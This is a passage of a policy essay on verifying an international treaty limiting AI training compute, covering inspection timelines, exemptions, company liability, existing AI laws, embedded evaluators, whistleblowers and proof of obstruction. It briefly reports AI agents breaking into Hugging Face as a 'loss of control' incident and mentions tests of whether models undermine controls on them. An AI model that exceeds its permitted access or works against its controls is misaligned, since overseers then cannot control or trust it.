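| US chemical weapons statute | The President | Not under the statute, though the Convention still requires it | The President keeps inspectors out of any facility |

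States can also object to individual inspectors. The US President may do so if a person's participation would put the country's security or economic well-being at risk, and according to govinfo no court may review the decision. Such a right can weaken verification gradually. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced enrichment specialists, as its agreement with the agency allowed. An AI agreement could let the inspected state reject a limited number of people a year, as long as enough qualified inspectors remained.

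The Chemical Weapons Convention reduces the fear of spies by excluding nationals of both the accusing and the accused state from the inspection team. The MIRI draft, by contrast, requires inspectors representing the United States and China to be present before any monitored training run may start. This suits two governments that trust nobody else, and much of the world's AI expertise is in those two countries. But it means that Chinese officials would work inside American data centres, and American officials inside Chinese ones.

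### Why a visit comes too late

At a facility that a state has declared, the chemical weapons rules can allow 39 hours to pass between the shortest permitted notice and the start of the inspection:

- 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country
- up to 24 hours to reach the site
- up to 3 hours for a briefing

At an undeclared site, the state has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive, or 120 hours from the notice, to give them access. With 10,000 H100-equivalents, B could finish one banned run in the first case and four in the second. The IAEA's protocol normally requires 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a place on a site where inspectors are already working. Even two hours is most of the time 100,000 chips would need for a run.

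Chemical production may leave traces that a sample can reveal days later, whereas a data centre's operator can delete computer files. The chemical weapons rules try to keep evidence on site by monitoring departing vehicles, but they exempt people and their private cars, and a person could carry out a 200-gigabyte model on a pocket-sized drive. Managed access for AI therefore has to apply mainly to instruments and record-keeping that run continuously, with visits to confirm that they are working.

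### Four kinds of secret

Military and intelligence agencies would have the strongest claim to an exemption. They may not want outsiders to know what their computers are working on, or even how busy those computers are. Under the chemical weapons rules, they could shroud the machines and log them off before the inspectors came in. This makes sense at a chemical plant, where the computers are incidental, but logging off the machines in a data centre would stop the activity that the inspectors had come to check. B should be able to shroud labels and screens, but should have to leave serial numbers visible and keep the monitoring instruments running.

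An agency could also avoid much of the problem by housing its AI chips apart from unrelated computers, as the MIRI draft already asks parties to do. If B kept its intelligence databases on ordinary processors in another building, inspectors would have no reason to go there.

The second kind of secret is a model's *weights*, or parameters. Anyone with a copy can run the model, so a leak could give a rival the result of a very expensive training run. Scher and colleagues want verification to be narrowly scoped, but under their Article IV the Technical Body receives copies of models from monitored runs on request, including the finished model. The Technical Body is also to share information about these runs with the United States and China, and the article does not exclude the model itself from that information.

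Inspectors can check a FLOP limit without taking the model's weights away, by comparing hashes and re-running samples in a guarded building. Testing what a model can do requires access to it, but inspectors could also run those tests at the owner's site. Article IV already bars them from removing storage devices from a training facility. A ban on taking the weights in any form would be a safe exemption, provided the owner kept them available for testing.

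Customers' questions and the answers to them also need protection. Most checks don't need this content, because power use and traffic depend much more on the amount of work than on its subject. The content is harder to protect when a sample of real requests is re-run, because the computer that repeats the work must process what the customer wrote. That computer could sit in the neutral centre described earlier and report only whether the answers matched.

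American law on chemical inspections shows how to word such a limit. According to OpenJurist's *22 USC 6724*, inspections do not extend to financial, pricing, personnel or research data "unless required by the Convention", so the treaty's requirements override the exclusion. If an AI agreement excluded research data without a similar condition, B could withhold its training code and most of its logs.

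Encrypted traffic poses a different difficulty, because even B does not know all of its content. As with missile telemetry, a ban on encryption would expose far more than verification requires. Inspectors could instead record where the data goes, when it is sent and how much there is. In the earlier example of training a 100-billion-parameter model, the servers exchanged 200 gigabytes after each step. An answer of 1,000 tokens is about 4 kilobytes of text, so one exchange equals roughly 50 million answers. That much traffic would be hard to hide in a text service but easier to hide among video files, and new training methods may need much less of it. An exemption for encrypted content is therefore safe only if combined with checks on the chips themselves.

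### Less physical access under the MIRI draft

Article VII, paragraph 5, lets the Technical Body treat data centres differently depending on how likely they are to be used for AI and how sensitive they are for national security. More sensitive sites might have more automated monitoring, fewer visits by foreign inspectors and stricter security during visits.

Scher and colleagues give two reasons for treating sites differently. A site that once trained the most advanced models needs closer monitoring than one that never did, and governments are more likely to accept an agreement that intrudes less on their armed forces and intelligence agencies. They insist that the sensitive sites still need verification. They concede that different treatment could damage the agreement if countries see it as unfair.

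The two criteria can conflict. A military cluster that trains AI models is both highly sensitive and very likely to be used for AI, and the draft does not specify which criterion should prevail. It also leaves open who decides whether a site is sensitive. If B could decide this alone, it would have a reason to put its most capable chips under military control.

On a strict reading, paragraph 5 leaves no gap in verification, because it changes only the method. Paragraph 1 still requires continuous on-site verification of every large cluster, and paragraph 3 requires the chips to be off if the available methods cannot give enough assurance. However, the automated methods meant to replace inspectors at sensitive sites are the least developed, and Scher and colleagues expect to rely on inspectors or shutdowns until those methods mature. By their reasoning, a military data centre that limited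 inspectors' access today would probably have to stay switched off.

The United States and China could escape that result, because the draft lets them veto decisions about their own data centres. If the Technical Body found that it could not verify an American intelligence site, the United States could block the finding. Any country besides these two would have to join the Executive Council to do the same. Preventing council members from vetoing decisions about their own sites would therefore resolve both the objection about unfairness and the objection about a gap.

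Sites would still be treated differently, but equal assurance matters more than equal methods. The INF Treaty let American inspectors monitor the Votkinsk factory from outside by checking the vehicles that left it, because any missile had to pass through the gate. Inspectors at the gate of a data centre would learn much less. Other countries may still resent an arrangement that sends inspectors into their universities but uses sensors at American and Chinese military sites. The test-ban treaty gives all parties an equal right to verify and an equal obligation to accept verification, in order to prevent such complaints. An AI treaty could adopt the same rule and let any party request reduced access on the same terms.

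### When the data centre is a target

Physical protection is a separate problem, because B may trust the inspectors with its secrets and still fear a military attack. In early March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain. In April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened to destroy the Stargate data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi. An owner who strengthens a roof or hides a cooling plant may therefore be protecting the site from attack, not concealing a training run.

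Hardening and camouflage need different rules. Concrete walls, earth banks and spare power supplies make a building harder to destroy but do not hide its location, so a treaty can allow them if B notifies the inspectors first. Camouflage hides a building from A's satellites as well as from attackers. The parties could permit it at sites where instruments inside keep working and inspectors can still enter. A would lose a rough estimate of the cooling capacity but keep the better evidence from meters and chip counts. At a site without such instruments, A may have only the outside view, so B should not obstruct it.

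Defences against drones can also accidentally interfere with verification, because some jam radio signals and satellite navigation. Instruments with wired connections would mostly avoid this. If B builds decoys, it should tell the inspectorate which buildings are empty, although a rival government that receives this information could aim at the real ones.

The MIRI draft would help an attacker considerably. B's register shows where its chips are and how they are connected, and a verification team should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours of an international airport. Scher and colleagues say they want chips concentrated partly so that other states can disable them more easily if a party breaks the agreement. They see this threat as a deterrent, but it may also give B a reason to leave a data centre off the register.

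Inspections did not protect Iran's nuclear sites. In June 2025 Israel attacked them, and the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, all of which the IAEA had been inspecting. Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency the following month. The locations had been public for years, and there is no public evidence that inspectors supplied targets. But other governments could reasonably conclude that admitting inspectors would not protect them from attack.

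Keeping the addresses of the largest data centres secret would achieve little, since satellites can find them. Plans of the power supply, cooling and internal cables deserve more protection, because they show which small part of a site is the one whose loss would disable the rest. Inspectors could study these plans on the premises without taking copies. START I offers a precedent for sharing locations confidentially, as the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for their strategic weapons under a classified agreement. The precedent is imperfect, though, because their missiles were harder to destroy than data centres and each side could retaliate.

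India and Pakistan have gone further. They signed an agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. A similar pledge for AI could cover any data centre while its monitoring is working, which would give B a reason to declare its sites and keep the sensors on. The pledge would not stop an attack by a country outside the agreement, and the parties would have to reconcile it with the sabotage that Article XII of the MIRI draft allows.

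### Conditions for a narrow exemption

Under a limit as strict as MIRI's, an exemption should meet all of these conditions:

1. It protects specified information, such as a customer's messages or a model's weights. It never exempts a whole building or agency.
2. B names the sensitive areas in its register, as the IAEA's protocol allows, and agrees on substitute methods before the chips start. Negotiating afterwards could take longer than a banned run.
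3. If a substitute method fails or B withdraws it, the chips stop automatically and stay off until monitoring resumes.
4. People independent of B judge whether the substitute gives enough assurance. B may argue its case but has no veto.
5. Every party can request reduced access on the same terms, and the agreement caps the number of chips at such sites.

The cap is necessary because small uncertainties add up. Even under the best power monitoring described earlier, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete a banned run undetected in about 20 days. If sensitive sites held 100,000 chips in total and power monitoring were the only check, they could do so in two days.

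Some governments will reject these terms for their most secret work, especially in wartime. They could do that work on ordinary processors, or with no more than 16 H100-equivalents at a site. Otherwise the parties would need a looser limit on AI, one under which a few unmonitored military data centres could not produce a decisive advantage.

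## Could AI companies be bound directly?

Companies run most large AI data centres, but a treaty normally binds only the states that join it. A state can impose the duty on its companies through its own law, as the United States did for chemical weapons inspections. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States give officials access to models and documents but not to the machines.

If the guards who turned A's inspector away worked for a private company, international law would not usually treat their acts as acts of the state. So if B had promised only that its government would not impede verification, it would not have broken that promise. The treaty should therefore oblige B to ensure that companies on its territory comply. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention similarly requires each member to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing what the Convention forbids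 states to do, including by passing criminal laws.

B could bind companies by statute, licence or contract. A statute binds every company, whether or not it agrees. Under a licensing scheme, B could require permission to run more than 16 H100-equivalents and grant it only to operators that accept inspectors and sensors. An operator that obstructed them would lose the right to run its chips. A contract binds only those who sign it, but a government can insist on one when a company wants something from it.

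The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks, negotiates agreements of this kind. The law requires these agreements to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, according to *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a Homeland Security News Wire article by someone who worked on them.

Treaties occasionally bind companies directly. Under the Euratom Treaty of 1957, which governs civil nuclear energy in the European Union, the European Commission's inspectors have access at all times to the places, data and people that deal with nuclear material. The Commission can also punish companies. In 1990 it temporarily put a German fuel manufacturer, ANF Lingen, under outside administration for exporting nuclear material without declaring it. This worked because the member states had already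 agreed to let common institutions make and enforce law for them. The United States and China share no such institutions and are unlikely to create them for AI.

### The American law on chemical inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 makes it unlawful for any person to willfully refuse entry or inspection, or to "disrupt, delay, or otherwise impede an inspection" (govinfo). "Any person" covers the company, its managers and its guards. In 2006 Congress used almost the same words to protect the IAEA's additional inspections in the United States (govinfo), so the wording can be adapted to other technologies.

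The US constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, so inspectors need the owner's consent or a warrant. If the owner of a declared plant refuses a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant, which does not require evidence of wrongdoing. For a challenge inspection without consent, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, and must give the judge the evidence or reasons that the accusing state supplied. The warrant must specify the areas, documents and computers that the inspectors may examine, and identify the inspectors and the American officials accompanying them.

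Both requirements would cause problems when applied to AI. If a judge took two days to decide on a warrant, 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. And if A had learned of a hidden data centre by intercepting messages, it might have to reveal the interception to B's government and courts or go without the warrant. The United States faced a similar choice in the dispute over Soviet missile telemetry.

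A licence could avoid the delay at declared sites, because the operator would consent to inspections before starting its chips. A company might still argue in court that the government had forced it to consent. American courts allow inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, but in 2015 the Supreme Court named only four, among them mining and firearms dealing. Data centres would not obviously qualify. Congress expected such lawsuits when it passed the 1998 Act, which let companies challenge its constitutionality and, for roughly its first two years, required courts to hear these cases ahead of almost all others. An undeclared site would have no licence, so inspectors would still need a warrant.

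The penalties in the U.S. Code are modest. A company that impedes an inspection may have to pay up to $25,000, and each further day of obstruction counts as a new violation. Failing to keep or submit the required records costs up to $5,000 per violation. Anyone who knowingly does either can also go to prison for up to a year. Courts can order a company to stop obstructing inspections and comply with the Convention.

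Leaking carries a heavier penalty. An American official or an employee of the Convention's inspectorate who willfully discloses a company's protected information faces up to five years in prison. This helps inspections, because companies are more likely to let inspectors in if they can expect them to keep what they learn confidential.

For a large data centre, a fine of $25,000 a day would be too low. Suppose B's law required chips to stop whenever their monitoring failed, and an operator had to decide whether to obey. With the chip price from Scher and colleagues again spread over four years, the operator would compare:

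- Cost of 10,000 idle H100s: about $214,000 a day
- Fine for leaving them on: $25,000 a day

The operator would save more than eight times the fine by breaking the law. American agencies raise such fines for inflation, but not by enough to close this gap. A fine for each chip would work better. At $100 per unmonitored H100-equivalent per day, this operator would owe $1 million a day. The threat of prison probably matters more to managers than either fine.

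The Act also protects only "an inspection". Cutting the feed from a sensor when no inspector is visiting might not be covered. An AI version could read:

> No person may refuse, disrupt, delay or otherwise impede an inspection of an AI compute facility, or disable, bypass or falsify an approved monitoring instrument or record. Any person who does so willfully commits an offence. If chips run without the required monitoring, the facility's licence holder must pay a penalty for each chip and each day, whoever caused the interruption.

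The last sentence lets B fine the operator without finding out who cut the cable. It would not apply to running time that the maintenance clause allows.

Only B's government can enforce such a law. Under the 1998 Act, for example, American officials impose the fines, and the President may refuse an inspection on national security grounds. If B's government had ordered the obstruction, it would be very unlikely to prosecute the company for obeying. A statute is therefore useful against companies that act on their own, but A still needs a claim against B itself.

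### What existing AI laws cover

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand the technical documentation that providers must keep and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The documentation includes how much computation was used in training and how long the training took. An inspector would want to compare these figures with a facility's records.

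If this information is insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a risk that could affect the whole EU, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for withholding information, supplying misleading information or denying access to the model. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, so refusing would be much riskier than under the American chemical weapons law.

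However, neither article lets officials enter a data centre, count chips or install a sensor. Providers of models that pose a systemic risk must protect the models' physical infrastructure against cyberattack, and the Commission could ask for documents about this protection. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times MIRI's limit for new training runs. The law does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or to a model that its developer never offers in the EU.

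The European Commission has stronger powers under EU competition law than under the AI Act. Its officials can enter a company's offices during a cartel investigation and seal rooms overnight. In 2008 the Commission fined the German energy company E.ON €38 million over a broken seal, although it had not shown that anyone had removed documents from the room. Officials would need new legislation to seal server racks under the AI Act.

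The Commission could use its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only from 2 August 2026. Its cases against large companies usually take years, so by early December there had been little time to see how it would respond to a refusal.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained on more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish a safety framework. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers, including for materially false statements about catastrophic risks. The law does not provide for inspections of data centres.

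An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have been more useful for verification. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a very large model, and to be able to shut down those customers' work.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also concentrates on developers' safety plans and incident reports, the latter due within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 deals with audits. For a treaty, what auditors may see matters more than how often they audit. They might uncover an undeclared run by comparing job logs with power readings, but not by reading a developer's safety plan. The United States would need a federal law in any case, because a treaty partner could not rely on inspection rules that varied by state.

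### Promises with no law behind them

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The accord calls for internal controls on each company's models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee them all. None of these measures concerns access to data centres. Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out computing on a very large scale, did not sign.

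The companies wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt these measures. Homeland Security News Wire points out that a government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement because they would make a breach impossible to prove. The companies use "will" only when promising to meet regularly and set standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a firmer closing sentence, in which the companies say they are "committed to doing this". But the accord has no legal force, so a company that broke this commitment would risk only its reputation. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

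Earlier in September, Anthropic and OpenAI had gone further by promising to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside specialists who work inside the company. More than 100 researchers and others soon set out conditions for this in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for evaluators to have full editorial control, no payment that depends on the findings, and "robust protections against interference from the evaluated companies". The last condition is a private equivalent of the non-interference duty.

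Anthropic began an access arrangement in October with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can dispute these publicly without revealing what they cover.

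Anthropic plans three levels of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, investigate narrower questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) gives computing and training details as examples of information too commercially sensitive to publish. Treaty inspectors would need much of this information.

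A separate METR project shows how much a company can withhold from the public while cooperating with an evaluator. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to tell readers that evidence had been redacted and which findings depended on it.

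Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. This is a fair reason to keep the details from the public, but not from an inspectorate that could protect them.

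OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their tasks are narrower than the promise suggested. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. METR will concentrate on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for good results.

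The conditions also limit whom assessors can talk to. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR, the US radio network that produced the story, that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

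OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, accused the company of quietly abandoning Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says the pilots may well satisfy the White House accord but do not meet the September pledge. That seems right, because assessors who need permission to talk to most employees do not have ordinary employee access. The pilots are still worth having, since no law required OpenAI to admit anyone.

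| Rule or promise | What outsiders can reach | Who can act on a refusal | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chemical weapons law | Plants and their records | US government | Seek fines, prison sentences and court orders |
| EU AI Act | Models, source code and documents | European Commission | Fine the company up to 3% of turnover |
| California's AI law | Published safety plans and incident reports | State attorney general | Seek up to $1 million per violation |
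| White House accord | Whatever a company shows its chosen auditor | Nobody, under the accord itself | Criticise the company |
| Anthropic's arrangement with METR | Internal systems, with exceptions | METR | Publicly dispute redactions |
| OpenAI's pilots | Selected models, records and employees | The assessors | Publish the limits on their work |

The evaluators have agreements with the companies, so they could perhaps sue a company that broke the terms. But a court could enforce only those terms, not a chief executive's broader promise on social media. Foreign governments are not parties to the agreements, and the company can decline to renew them. To remedy this, a licence could require the operator to sign a contract that an international inspectorate could enforce directly.

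General law may also apply to a company that doesn't keep its promises. In November California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general described that summer's break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at the AI model host Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". But a lawsuit of this kind comes after the harm and does not give inspectors access to data centres.

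The right to report a refusal is the best feature of the evaluators' agreements. An inspectorate should have it too, and its reports should have legal effect. METR can tell readers that a redaction affected its conclusions, but its readers cannot do anything about it. If inspectors gave the same notice under a treaty, the operator could be required to stop the chips concerned until the inspectors had seen the evidence.

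### When several companies share one data centre

The partners in the Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi announced in May 2025 that the Emirati company G42 would build it, the American companies OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, and Nvidia would supply the chips. In such arrangements, the company that trains a model may not own the chips or control access to the building, and each company can obstruct verification or observation in its own way and then blame another.

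| Company | What it controls | How it could obstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Site operator | Doors, power and cooling | Turn inspectors away or cut a sensor's electricity |
| Chip owner | Purchase records, and where the chips go | Move or resell chips without notice |
| Cloud provider | Network, firmware and job logs | Route traffic around a tap or delete logs |
| Developer | Code, training data and model weights | Withhold a segment that inspectors want to re-run |

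The state where the data centre stands should answer for all the companies involved, because only its police can force entry. Within that state, one company should hold the facility's licence and pay any penalties, whoever caused the problem. International conventions already make the operator of a nuclear plant liable for accident damage, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. Victims therefore do not have to sort through the contracts before they can act, and nor would inspectors.

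The licence holder would need contracts that give it power over the others. Under the EU's data protection law, a company that processes personal data for another must allow audits and inspections, and must impose the same data protection obligations on any subcontractor. It remains liable if the subcontractor fails to meet them. An AI licence could similarly require every lease and cloud contract to provide for access by inspectors and the immediate cut-off of any customer that withholds evidence.

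The cloud provider is probably the best licence holder, since it controls the network and can stop a customer's jobs remotely. But if a developer rents 1,000 chips from each of ten providers, each provider knows about only a tenth of the work. The developer should therefore have a separate duty to declare the total, and the inspectorate should be able to compare the providers' logs.

A developer's home country can help when the data centre is abroad. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to extend their criminal law to their own citizens' acts anywhere. The United States can attach conditions to its export licences for AI chips, which would let it demand access at a site in the Emirates without an Emirati statute. But such conditions give control to the exporting country, not to China or an international body, and they do not cover chips that China makes for itself.

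National laws may also conflict. American law can require a cloud company to hand over data it controls in another country, while China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval. A Chinese company that received a request from an inspectorate could claim to be waiting for that approval while a run finished. The treaty should require each state to approve transfers of verification data in advance, through the same statute that creates the licence.

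### Confidentiality agreements and whistleblowers

Electricians, technicians and network engineers are among the people most likely to notice undeclared chips, but their contracts often forbid them to discuss the site. The MIRI draft would cancel such confidentiality agreements for people who report violations, but a court deciding a contract dispute might not apply a treaty clause unless national law requires it to. Each treaty party would therefore need a statute that makes the agreements unenforceable in those cases.

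A US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 because it had made witnesses in internal investigations promise not to discuss them without permission from its lawyers. The SEC knew of no case in which this had silenced anyone, but the restriction itself broke the rule. An AI law should also ban such restrictions without requiring proof that they silenced someone, because people who have been silenced are hard to find.

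California's AI law protects whistleblowers only if they are employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An electrician who reported finding unregistered servers would not qualify. The EU's whistleblower directive, which also covers reports of breaches of the AI Act, is broader. It extends to people working for contractors and suppliers, and they cannot waive their protection.

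Reporting to a foreign government is much more dangerous for the employee. Under American law, someone who passes on a trade secret knowing that this will benefit a foreign government can go to prison for up to 15 years. The law gives immunity to people who report suspected crimes in confidence, but only if they report to American officials or a lawyer. If an engineer at an American company told Chinese inspectors about a hidden cluster, cancelling her confidentiality agreement would not protect her from prosecution. A Chinese engineer who told American inspectors could face charges under China's counter-espionage law.

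The implementing statute should therefore name a lawful place to report, preferably the international inspectorate, and grant immunity from secrecy and espionage laws for reports made there. Governments will resist this for classified sites. They might accept it if the immunity covered only the facts inspectors need to start work, such as where the chips are, roughly how many there are and which instruments someone has bypassed. An engineer could then report a hidden data centre without disclosing what it was computing.

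## How would obstruction be proved, and what would follow?

A dead sensor or an engineer's tip gives A grounds for suspicion, but B usually holds the evidence that would settle the matter. Weak evidence should therefore be enough for minor responses, such as a question or a visit, while punishment should require much stronger evidence. The quickest remedy is to switch off the chips until monitoring resumes, which doesn't require proof of B's motives.

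### What "deliberate" and "impede" require

Under the 1972 wording, which the MIRI draft repeats, A must show that B concealed something deliberately and that this impeded verification.

"Deliberate" refers to purpose, at least in the sense SALT II gave it. The best evidence would be an order to cover the cooling units before A's next satellite pass. A will rarely have such an order, and may not want to produce one that a spy supplied. More often, A will have to infer the purpose from circumstances. Perhaps B built the roof a week after A asked about the building, B's other data centres in the same climate have no such roof, and B will not supply a floor plan. Each fact has an innocent explanation, so A's case depends on how strongly the facts together suggest that B meant to hide the cooling units.

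International law accepts inference from indirect evidence, within limits. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships, and Britain could not show who had laid them. In the Corfu Channel case (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a victim state may rely more freely on indirect evidence when another state has exclusive control of the territory, provided that the inferences leave no reasonable doubt. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines because its lookouts would have seen anyone laying them. A state could argue similarly about a building that only another state controls, although under the MIRI draft disputes go to the Executive Council rather than a court.

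Because "impede" refers to an effect, A has to show what it would have learned without the roof or the blackout. Doing so may expose its methods, as in the dispute over Soviet telemetry. The word is also vague about degree. A lot of ordinary building work would breach the duty if "impede" means "make harder", but if it means "prevent", B complies whenever A has a second sensor.

An agreement could instead list forbidden acts, such as leaving a sensor feed off for more than an hour without notice.

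| Test | What A must show when a feed stops | How a cheat could escape | How the test could hurt an honest operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | B stopped it in order to hide something | By preparing a plausible excuse | Rarely, unless A misreads a coincidence |
| Effect | A lost information it needed | By asking A exactly what it lost | A storm or a faulty part counts as a breach |
| List of acts | The feed was off for longer than the limit | By finding an act that is not on the list | A late report counts as a breach |

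A list of specific acts is best for everyday duties, because both sides can see whether an act took place. A test based on effect can cover acts the drafters did not foresee. Intent should matter mainly for the penalty, since a government that sabotages a sensor deserves a harsher one than a government whose technician forgot to file a report.

Article II of the MIRI draft removes the need to prove motive in one case. It treats unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits as aimed at superintelligence, whatever the developer says. The draft does not extend this presumption to concealment, so although A need not prove why B trained a large model, it may have to prove that B built a roof to hide something.

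### How much a blackout proves

An invented example shows how far one piece of evidence should move A. Before anything goes wrong, A thinks there is a 5% chance that B is cheating. In a given period, a cheat has a 60% chance of a sensor blackout and an honest operator has a 10% chance. Out of 1,000 cases like B's:

- 50 are cheats, and 60% of them, or 30, have a blackout
- 950 are honest, and 10% of them, or 95, have a blackout
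- chance that a blackout comes from a cheat = 30 ÷ (30 + 95) = 24%

A cheat is six times as likely as an honest operator to have a blackout, but after one blackout B is still probably honest. If a second, independent blackout follows, 18 of the 30 cheats and 9.5 of the 95 honest operators remain, and the chance that B is cheating rises to 18 ÷ 27.5, or about 65%.

The second calculation fails if both blackouts have the same cause. If a bad batch of power supplies caused the first one, an honest operator might have a 50% chance of another, so 47.5 of the 95 honest cases remain. The chance of cheating is then 18 ÷ (18 + 47.5), or about 27%, hardly more than after one blackout. Inspectors should check whether the instruments share a power line, a software version or a technician before treating two faults as separate evidence.

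The result also depends heavily on how suspicious A was at the start.

| A's starting estimate | After one blackout | After two independent blackouts | After two with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 27% | 7% |
| 5% | 24% | 65% | 27% |
| 20% | 60% | 90% | 64% |

Two governments can therefore look at the same sensor log and disagree in good faith about what it proves. Inspectors could measure the 10% figure from faults at monitored sites, but nobody can measure the 60% figure, because there is no sample of known cheats. A competent cheat might keep every sensor working and train its model in another building.

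B's reaction may reveal more than the blackout did. Suppose that after the first blackout A asks to send an inspector the same day, and that 90% of cheating governments would refuse but only 5% of honest ones. A refusal raises the chance that B is cheating from 24% to 85%, and consent lowers it to 3%. But if 30% of honest governments would refuse for fear of exposing military secrets, a refusal raises it only to 49%. Agreeing on managed access in advance gives an honest government less reason to refuse, so a later refusal is much stronger evidence of cheating.

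How sure A needs to be of cheating before it acts depends on how much damage a mistake would do. If a needless inspection does a tenth as much damage as a missed violation, A should request an inspection whenever the chance of cheating is above about 9%. If wrongly imposed sanctions do nine times as much damage as a missed violation, A should impose them only when the chance is above 90%. On these figures, one blackout is enough to justify an inspection, but two are not enough to justify sanctions.

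The MIRI draft does not set a clearly higher standard of proof for more severe responses. It requires "credible information" for a challenge inspection and "credible evidence" for Protective Actions, which can include military strikes. Strikes must also be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, but none of these conditions specifies how certain the attacker must be.

### The missiles that left Votkinsk without an X-ray

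The INF Treaty allowed the Soviet factory at Votkinsk to keep making the SS-25, a long-range missile that closely resembled the banned SS-20. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres, according to the Federation of American Scientists. American inspectors at the gate were to use an X-ray machine called CargoScan to look inside the canisters. In February 1990 the inspectors declared the machine ready, but the Soviets disagreed.

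An official American history, also published by the Federation of American Scientists, describes what followed. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the factory, and Soviet officials would not let the Americans scan it. Both sides agreed to keep it in a building in the American compound while their governments talked. On the evening of 9 March the factory's officials moved it out anyway. The American commander then asked them to open the canister, as the treaty's inspection protocol allowed, and they did. Two more missiles left that day after the inspectors examined the railcars by hand, without scanning them.

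Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, recalls in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that they shone torches into the open canister and saw three stages, so the missile appeared to be an SS-25. The Americans therefore lost little information about the first missile but had weaker evidence about the other two.

The Americans based their right to scan on the treaty and on a memorandum the two governments had signed in December 1989. The Soviet officials objected over X-ray safety, the storage of the tapes and the joint operating procedures. Lifflander adds that they worried about the missile's solid fuel and design secrets. Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) reported that they said the machine did not match the memorandum's technical description, and that they wanted it to photograph only what was needed to establish the missile's dimensions.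 Waiting also exposed the factory to fines for late deliveries.

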